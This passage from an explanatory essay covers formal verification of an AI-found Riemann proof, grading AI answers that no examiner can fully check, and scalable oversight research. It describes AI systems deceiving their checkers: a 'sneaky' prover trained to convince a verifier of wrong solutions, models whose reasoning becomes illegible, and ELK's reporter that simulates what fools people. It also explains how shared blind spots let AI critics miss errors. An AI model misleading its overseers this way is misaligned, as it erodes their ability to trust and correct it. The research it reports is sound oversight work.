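A small program called the kernel makes these comparisons. It works the same way whether *A* is "it is raining" or a statement about primes, because it only matches symbols by rule, like the man in Searle's room. The check also doesn't depend on where the proof came from. A Lean user can replace the whole proof above with the word `grind`, which tells a search program to look for one. The kernel should reject a bad proof whether it comes from a faulty search program or a language model. Each theorem can use earlier ones, so a computer can check 819,000 small results this way, ending with the Riemann hypothesis.

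The kernel can therefore help people find gaps they would never have found themselves. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to look for the error it probably contained, and suggested writing the proof in Lean with the help of AI coding agents. Fukui had never used Lean, but after months of work he found that the last step required a claim the manuscript had never proved. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step checks, whereas Recchia's volunteers took the lack of an objection as a reason to accept an answer.

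### What people still have to judge

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), with four questions to ask about any Lean proof. He asks whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it could be exploiting a fault in Lean.

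Buzzard illustrates the first with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a very short proof of it, and somebody might announce that proof as a proof of Fermat's theorem.

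Formal statements can also be long. Buzzard mentions a version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library, Mathlib. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because Mathlib already included it. Mathlib's version is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then *s* has real part ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project behind this statement. The statement predates the proof by more than a year, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. The project also used Mathlib's definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

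A reader who doesn't want to rely on a definition of the zeta function can look at a consequence that doesn't involve it. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number *n* above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). Anyone can check individual cases with a calculator, but covering all of them requires a proof. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. For 5,040, the sum is 19,344, slightly above the limit of about 19,237.

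People also have to check what a proof assumes. Its author can add axioms, or write `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean continue as if a missing proof were there. Maier reports that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a search of the code found no `sorry`.

Describing a paper as "checked in Lean" can be misleading even if the code has no faults. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code, and says that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper may assume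 it does, much as lawyers assumed that a complete citation meant somebody had read the case.

### Checking the checker

The kernel itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), by the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton, cites an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, that passed both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker called nanoda. Using several checkers, like using three models for the doctors' traffic light, helps only if they don't share faults.

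Volunteers tested the Riemann proof with checkers that different authors had written in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checkers on an export of the proof that contained no executable code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Some of the longest runs were unfinished on 22 November, the day after the joint statement, but no checker had rejected the proof. By 26 November, six kernels had also accepted the compact version.

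DeMillo and Lipton object that this kind of trust has no final guarantee, since each checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and other software that might be faulty. That is true, but for a false proof to be accepted, faults would have to let it through on dozens of machines and in several independent programs. Human checking has no final guarantee either. Fukui cites Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician who found an error in one of his own key lemmas years after publishing it. Readers had missed the error because they trusted him and didn't check the technical details.

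### Is a correct proof enough?

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who compiled the code himself, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero. This settles the matter for people who mainly want to know whether the hypothesis is true. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, written before Alpöge's release, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. He has personal reasons to prefer computer checking. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and after years of work the journal's referees would say only that they were 99% certain. A formal proof, which took about 20 work-years, removed the remaining doubt.

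Even a proof that people can read may be unreliable. Masullo's 940-page attempt to prove the hypothesis became public on the same day as Alpöge's code. A human wrote it for human readers, but within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

DeMillo and Lipton take nearly the opposite view. In 1979 they argued with Alan Perlis that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. In their 2026 paper, they apply this argument to OpenAI's October release rather than to Alpöge's proof. They say that a proof nobody can read conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and that it is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

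DeMillo and Lipton also worry about definitions. Euler's formula says that in a solid with flat faces, the number of vertices plus the number of faces is two more than the number of edges. It holds for a cube, which has 8 vertices, 6 faces and 12 edges, but fails for a picture frame and for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to, and DeMillo and Lipton doubt that formal statements can avoid this kind of problem. They predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Riemann proof contradicts that prediction, and the worry about definitions has little force here because the statement of the hypothesis is short and has been studied for a long time.

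Just knowing that a hypothesis is true can be useful. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers, but it was guaranteed never to make a mistake only if a generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's code also proves the generalisation that the test needs, so the guarantee now holds whether or not anyone understands why. DeMillo and Lipton answer this kind of argument by saying that interesting work based on an unproved conjecture keeps its value either way. That may be true of the ideas, but someone who needs to know whether a number is prime needs the guarantee.

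The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof should be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight, and that the AI proofs are none of these. Readers of a traditional proof can in principle follow the argument themselves, so they don't have to take anybody's word for the theorem. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority.

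De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians take a lot on trust when they use results from outside their own field. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. Running a checker falls somewhere between following an argument and taking a colleague's word. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, but won't learn from it why the theorem holds.

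The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that no human being could reasonably claim to answer for such a document, or even to understand it. The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, but it did so on the day of the release, before the volunteers had finished their checks. The complaint about responsibility still applies, because Alpöge may not be able to explain why a particular step is there if a reader asks.

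Mathematicians had rarely needed to choose between certainty and understanding, because a proof usually gave them both. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for both. In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao had already argued for giving less credit to whoever proves a result first and more to "proof digestion". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as including in this exposition, refereeing and the search for a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". It also quotes Buzzard, whose criteria had helped to establish that the theorem was true, as saying after Alpöge's release: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

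### A related proof that experts could unpack

The results OpenAI released in October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same function. The full hypothesis implies that no zero has a real part above ½, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only some upper limit below 1 on the real parts. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker one.

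Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, less than two weeks after its release. They had a large advantage over anyone trying to read Alpöge's code, because the proof combined ideas they already knew. Some of its techniques came from Radziwiłł and from Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Alpöge's argument, by contrast, draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that Torres cites.

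So a proof found by an AI system can still be readable. The experts could also judge whether the argument contained ideas worth learning, which no kernel checks. But this took specialists' time. Friedman reports that OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result. Few of the other papers are likely to get as much attention from leading experts.

### Asking models to explain the larger proof

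Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the Riemann proof enormously, and plans to write it up properly and give talks. The simplification began almost at once, with a compact version that appeared on 25 November and proves the same five theorems in about one hundred and fiftieth of the length. At a hundred lines an hour, someone working full-time would need about 87 years to read the original and seven months to read the compact version. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that how comprehensible a proof is depends largely on how short it is when written in familiar concepts, and that AI systems may make proofs longer by failing to introduce definitions that would avoid repetition. This gives some reason to expect further simplification, since a more readable version of an opaque proof may exist and models might help to find it.

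Length is only part of the problem, and attempts to explain the proof have made less progress. The 265-page guide covers only the zeta function and reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. AI agents have also produced a unit-by-unit reading of the compact version, but as of Fukui's paper no human had refereed it.

If a model produces an explanation that number theorists can follow, it will be easier to check than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Readers can compare each part of the explanation with the public code of the Riemann proof, whereas Haiku's account described a process hidden inside the model. They could also ask for a Lean version of any doubtful claim. A good explanation would answer much of De Toffoli and Duede's objection, because it would give people the insight they want, even if a model wrote it.

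A clear explanation of the proof would be weaker evidence that the model understood it. Models have read many mathematical expositions, and they can state a concept correctly and then misapply it. An examiner would learn more from altered questions, as in Turing's oral examination. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail somewhere when applied to their function. Someone who understands the proof should be able to say where it fails and why, and whether a small change to the argument would move the failure elsewhere.

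On an ability-based account, an AI system that answered many such questions well would understand the proof, perhaps better than any person does now. Someone with a model-based account would also want to know how the system arrived at its answers.

Finding the proof is some evidence of understanding. Nobody could produce 17 million lines of valid proof by typing at random, just as nobody could store Block's list of conversations. But Lean can immediately check whether a step works, so a model can try many small steps and keep the ones that pass without understanding how they fit together. Claude also had an expert to guide it. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge worked with Claude repeatedly, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. It would be hard to tell how much of the understanding behind the proof was Claude's, even with a full record of its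 exchanges with Alpöge.

### Why few fields can copy the method

Before a computer can check an answer as it checked this one, people need to state the question exactly, agree on the rules for answering it, and define every term. Mathematicians spent years on this preparation. Hales reports that the Mathlib library has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. It still lacks the definitions needed to state some famous problems.

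Outside mathematics, an answer usually also depends on facts about the world. A pharmacist could write a dosing rule in Lean and prove that a patient with a given weight and kidney function should receive 50 milligrams. The kernel could confirm the deduction, but not that the scales were accurate or that the rule suits this patient. Friedman draws on the philosopher René Descartes to make a similar point. We learn about the world through our senses, which can deceive us, while mathematicians study abstract objects and can therefore apply much stricter doubt. In law, people often disagree about the terms themselves. Two lawyers may accept the same facts and still dispute whether a delay was "reasonable", and if one wrote a formal definition, the other would dispute it.

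Software comes closest, because programmers can prove that a program does what its specification requires. But people still have to decide whether the specification is right. For the Riemann hypothesis, the specification is a single sentence that mathematicians have studied for more than 160 years. The specification for a hospital's prescribing system could run to hundreds of pages, and if it gives the wrong dose for children, a program that meets it will prescribe that dose.

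## Grading answers that no examiner can fully check

Lean's kernel could check Alpöge's proof, but most long answers aren't written in Lean, so somebody has to read them. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to grade such answers even if nobody can follow them from beginning to end.

They expect ordinary testing to break down when one or more of these conditions hold:

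- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- There is no trustworthy answer key. A model may supply one, but people can't practically verify it.
- People can't assess a complete answer.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one.

Mathematics is closest to this point. Research mathematicians reportedly needed months to write the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, a recent test. Humanity's First Exam showed that people can still write easy questions that models get wrong, so the first condition applies mainly to tests of expert knowledge.

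### Ruling on one alleged error

A mathematician who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is free of mistakes may still be able to tell whether one line follows from the line before. Marro and colleagues use the word "witness" for evidence that settles a dispute over a claimed error, such as a counterexample, a slip in the algebra or a test that a program fails. Their method is for fields where wrong answers have witnesses that someone can check by reading a short excerpt.

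The procedure has five steps:

1. A model, the questioner, writes a question on a set topic and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for mistakes in that answer and faults in the question. If a single complaint holds up, the question is out.
3. The other models answer the question.
4. The questioner either accepts each answer or makes a specific complaint and supplies a witness. It can also complain that an answer skips so much that nobody could check it.
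5. The two models can debate the complaint for up to five turns each, and models not involved in the dispute then vote on it. If they don't all agree, a person rules on that complaint alone.

In one published example, an answer about infinite-dimensional spaces gave a formula for the size of an operator and called it the trace norm. The critic correctly objected that the formula was for a different measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Someone can check this objection without reading the rest of the answer. If an operator's only nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the formula gives √(3² + 4²) = 5, while the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7.

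An answer is critique-resilient if, within a fixed amount of effort, no critic makes a complaint of error or obscurity that the judge upholds. If the judge is reliable, an upheld complaint of error shows that the answer is wrong, but a critique-resilient answer may still contain a mistake that nobody found. The result also depends on who looked for mistakes and for how long, as with Voevodsky's lemma.

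### How the scores work

Each attempt ends in a win for the answerer or the questioner, and a formula like the one behind chess ratings turns the results into scores:

Pr(answer survives) = σ(*β* − *α* − *δ*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

Here *β* is the answerer's strength, *α* is the questioner's strength, and *δ* is how much harder this question is than the questioner's usual ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%. If *β* is 1, *α* is 0 and *δ* is 0.5, the total is 0.5 and the answer has about a 62% chance of surviving. Against a stronger questioner with an *α* of 1, the total falls to −0.5 and the chance drops to about 38%. A computer estimates all three values from the wins and losses, so nobody has to label any question as hard.

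*α* combines two abilities, writing difficult questions and spotting mistakes in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered separating them but found that the results don't allow it, because a surviving answer is recorded the same way whether the question was easy or the questioner missed an error. If every questioner overlooks a certain kind of mistake, the models that make it will get higher scores than they deserve.

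### Eight models in mathematics

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had up to five tries to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8. This left 271 questions and 1,897 attempts to answer them, of which answerers won 1,226.

The scores were stable. When fitted to four-fifths of the data, they correctly predicted 92% of the remaining outcomes, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answer would survive. The ranking also agreed fairly well with results from three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). But four of the models scored above 80% in every competition and the other four below 30%, so the agreement mostly shows that the method can separate these two groups. It is weaker evidence that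 the method can rank the strongest models, which is what a new test is needed for.

People had to rule on only 44 answers and 17 disputes about whether a question was valid. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. Counting preliminary rounds, they ruled on 186 complaints, which took about 90 hours.

When the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with models, including GPT-3.5, the ranking hardly changed (correlations of 0.98 to 1). On the project's website, Marro and colleagues infer that if GPT-3.5 can referee GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can referee the next generation of models. The result is weak support for such a large claim, because the models decided only the disputes that had gone to people. Those were 44 of 1,897 outcomes, and changing some of them can't move the ranking much.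 In the example about norms, GPT-3.5 was also the only one of six judges to reject the complaint, on the grounds that the answerer had dealt with the errors by admitting them.

A separate analysis gives better evidence that judging complaints is easier than answering questions. With the stronger GPT-5.4 as the reference, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 95% of the time. But unfounded complaints seem to have been rare. When the judges in the main procedure were unanimous about an answer, they upheld 566 complaints and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld everything would have agreed with them 98% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can resist a false complaint from a clever critic.

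Marro and colleagues also looked for mistakes that had escaped criticism. They compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among pairs from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both answers share.

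### Planting an error to test the checker

To learn how many errors a checker misses, researchers need to know where some errors are. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, the alignment researcher Jan Leike recommended a simple method. Researchers would take a real request and a model's answer, then make a second copy of the answer with a flaw added, such as changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a summary of a contract. They would then show a checker one of the two copies, chosen at random, and see whether the checker finds the flaw.

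The experimenters don't need to know whether the original summary was correct, because they know what they changed. They can therefore use real tasks too hard for any available expert, which isn't possible with sandwiching. They can also compare people working alone with people who have an AI assistant. Leike described a test of this kind in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model.

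An audience member objected to Leike that a checker might catch a planted flaw only because the altered sentence looks out of place. Leike agreed that flaws should resemble natural ones and said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice. One precaution would be to make harmless edits to other copies and see whether the checker flags those too.

Researchers have since used planted errors to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The systems found nearly all of his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. The best system then found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. One was a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system mentioned the omission.

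Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and a checker that objects to everything would find every planted error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore also included clean copies. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve systems. The highest detection rates were 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. Misreported citations in astrophysics were especially hard to catch. The researchers' own system, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%.

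Suppose a checker catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. If 20 out of 100 answers are wrong and the checker catches natural errors at the same rate, it passes 72 sound answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 5% of the answers that pass are wrong, down from 20%. But if natural errors are harder to find and the checker catches only 40% of them, 12 wrong answers pass and the figure is 14%. The usefulness of a planted-error test therefore depends heavily on how realistic the planted errors are.

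### Naming the flaw

A checker can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, so a correct verdict doesn't show that it found the mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,432 usable samples of long-form reasoning for testing both whether a checker reaches the right verdict and whether it finds the mistake. Experts marked the solutions as sound or flawed, and for most of the flawed ones they noted where or what the error was. Some of the flaws are mistakes that models made on their own, and others were inserted by experts or by models told to do so.

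For each task, the table compares the best of eight models with human experts. The verdict score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker passes flawed work or rejects sound work.

| Material | Verdict score, model | Verdict score, expert | Named the error, model | Named the error, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
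| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

These figures favour the models somewhat, because the researchers picked the best one for each task after seeing the results. The medical expert was a single clinician, whose answers they compared with a reference built from several clinicians' views, so the score of 34% may partly reflect disagreement among doctors. Even so, models from 2025 were about as good as the available experts at finding many of these flaws, which supports using models as critics.

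The best model and the expert both did much worse with arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code but gave a bad reason for it. The model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these cases and the expert in 26%. A wrong conclusion apparently helps a reader find the mistake, so critics may be particularly likely to miss a gap in the proof of a true theorem.

### Critics with the same blind spots

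Using models as critics works less well if they make the same mistakes as the models they criticise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

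If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, this would rise to 8.8%.

Choosing a critic from another company helped little in the researchers' tests of 15 open models. When they used probes to read the models' judgements from their activations, pairs from different families had less correlated errors, but both models in a pair still accepted about 9% of false claims, roughly the same as in pairs from one family. Choosing a more accurate critic would help more than choosing a less closely related one.

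Adding critics also has limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both report that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable. Stronger critics may miss fewer errors, as Marro and colleagues expect, but the errors they do miss are more likely to be shared by the whole pool.

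Their experiment was more exposed to this problem than the word "adversarial" suggests. Every model checked the questioner's answer, but only the questioner checked the other models' answers. Of the 1,226 answers that survived, 1,201 did so because the questioner did not object.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. They ask models separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and a grader can detect it without doing the arithmetic. The check misses models that consistently choose the false claim.

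### Errors with no short proof

Marro and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit every field. In a dispute over whether a delay was reasonable, there may be no wrong line to point to. Omissions are hard to point out even when the facts are clear, because a critic can't quote a warning that is missing from a treatment plan. Litvak's seven undetected errors were omissions.

The method also measures whether answers withstand criticism, which is different from whether the system understands them. LOOK-UP's answers about falling objects would satisfy any critic who asked only about times in its table. Marro and colleagues' scores predict results on new questions in the same areas of mathematics, and someone with an ability-based account of understanding could count that as evidence of some understanding. They would learn more from a system's performance as questioner, because finding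 the flaw in an unfamiliar argument is harder to do from memory than reciting a standard proof.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

One alternative to finding better checkers is to train models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

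The researchers then trained a second model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In their main example, it was about a thousandth the size of the prover, the model that wrote the solutions. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, the verifier trained on the prover's new solutions, and the prover had to find more convincing ones. The researchers could train the models this way because they already knew the answers to the problems.

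Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were correct more often. Although no person took part in the training, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. People found it harder to catch the sneaky prover in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, and a very small one made the training unstable.

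People can check a solution even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers, which isn't how it computed the sum, but its explanation is enough for someone who only needs to verify the result.

Making solutions easier to check made them less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved instead of 80%. They tried to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the same answer. In their own experiment with smaller models, this pair got 56.9% right, almost the same as the solver alone, while a single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way got 22.3%. The rewritten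 solutions looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

Solutions written by models trained in the usual way still tend to be hard for weaker models to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models parts of 84,000 solutions from 12 models and measured how much these parts helped the weaker models reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful solutions, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness, but one of the next most accurate ranked first.

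Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, mention a more striking case, in which GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in a puzzle game using an algebraic shorthand it had invented. Their remedy is to have a model write solutions during training with a weaker partner, a copy of the model from before the training. One of the two is chosen at random to write each new word. The stronger model is rewarded only if the joint solution reaches the right answer, so the training favours steps that the weaker one can continue.

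On competition mathematics, a model trained this way scored as well on its own as a normally trained one. When it later took turns with the weaker partner, one reasoning step each, the pair scored 99.8% of what the model had scored alone, compared with 94.3% when the normally trained model was paired with the partner. Jiao and colleagues caution that the partner may succeed without understanding the steps it was given, for example by correcting errors or working out some of the problem itself. The partner also began as a copy of the stronger model, so it may follow a style of reasoning that a person would not.

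## Training models that know more than their supervisors

A patient who believes a wrong answer mostly harms herself. But if a rater approves a wrong answer during reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust the model to give more answers like it, and every later user may receive them. Training also magnifies raters' mistakes, because a wrong answer they approve receives the same reward as a correct one. Suppose a model tries many answers to a question, and 10% are correct, 5% are wrong but convincing, and the rest are obviously wrong. Raters approve the correct and the convincing answers, so a third of the answers they reward are wrong. If only 1% are correct on a harder question and 5% are still wrong but convincing, five out of six rewarded answers are wrong.

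### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on superalignment. This is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend when the systems are much more capable than people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes their premise that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They concluded that existing training methods would not work for such systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives the deadline as four years.

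The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people, and then have that system work out the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Evaluation is plainly easier for a proof in Lean, but Recchia's volunteers couldn't improve on GPT-4's answers with 16 hours of research. Alignment researchers checking work in their own field should do better than those volunteers, though they have no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check it for them.

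The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic to continue the work. The breakup is little evidence about whether the plan could have succeeded, because his complaint was about priorities and resources.

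### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the central difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to operate. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The system then picks actions that lead to footage its owners like, in which the diamond is still on its pedestal.

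Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one, so the footage looks normal. If the predictor is good enough to foresee the theft and the screen, it probably represents somewhere that the diamond is gone, which is the "latent knowledge" of the title. The system might even choose actions that put up such a screen, because the owners would like the resulting footage.

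The owners therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on examples that people have labelled after watching the footage. Christiano and his co-authors point out that this training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

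| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The human simulator and the direct translator earn the same reward whenever people can see what happened. When the screen fools people, they label the example "yes", and training penalises the direct translator for truthfully answering "no". If people label 1,000 examples and the screen fools them in 10, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990. If the owners left out all 10, the scores would be equal, but training still wouldn't favour the direct translator. The owners also can't leave out an example if they don't suspect that it fooled them.

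The argument assumes that the predictor has the information, that the owners can get labels only from people's judgement, and that some cases will fool even well-equipped people. Christiano and his co-authors also set a worst-case standard. They held that a satisfactory method should rule out a human simulator, though they did not claim that training would usually produce one. So they tested each proposed method by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail.

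One proposal was to favour the simplest reporter that fits the labels. This fails if the predictor represents the vault very differently from the way we do, say as a mass of particles with no objects, because translating from that representation could be more complicated than modelling a person. Another proposal was to favour the fastest reporter, since simulating a person's reasoning takes computation. But translation might take more. In 2022 ARC invited proposals from the public, received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but found none that met its standard.

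One reply is that direct translation may be much easier to learn than the worst case suggests. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", concepts that people also use because they help predict the world. If "the diamond is in the vault" is one of these, the reporter only has to find it. The Othello model is encouraging because a simple probe could read the board from its activations. But language models are also trained on a vast amount of text about what people believe and how they get fooled, so a human simulator may be easy to learn too.

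A second reply is to improve the supervision. If a debate or an AI critic leads the owners to notice the screen, they will label that example correctly. Better supervision leaves fewer misleading cases, and in practice it may do more good than a solution to the worst case. But some misleading cases will remain unless people can eventually follow everything the system knows.

Others object to rejecting a method because somebody can imagine it failing, since engineers rarely do this. The objection is reasonable when people can see failures and repair them. But the owners of the vault might not discover whether they had a truthful reporter or a human simulator until they tried to sell the diamond, because both would satisfy them equally.

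### A small model's labels for a large one

A thought experiment can't show how often training goes wrong in this way, so OpenAI's superalignment team looked for something it could measure. People can't yet supervise a model far more capable than they are on most tasks, but a small model can supervise a large one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest.

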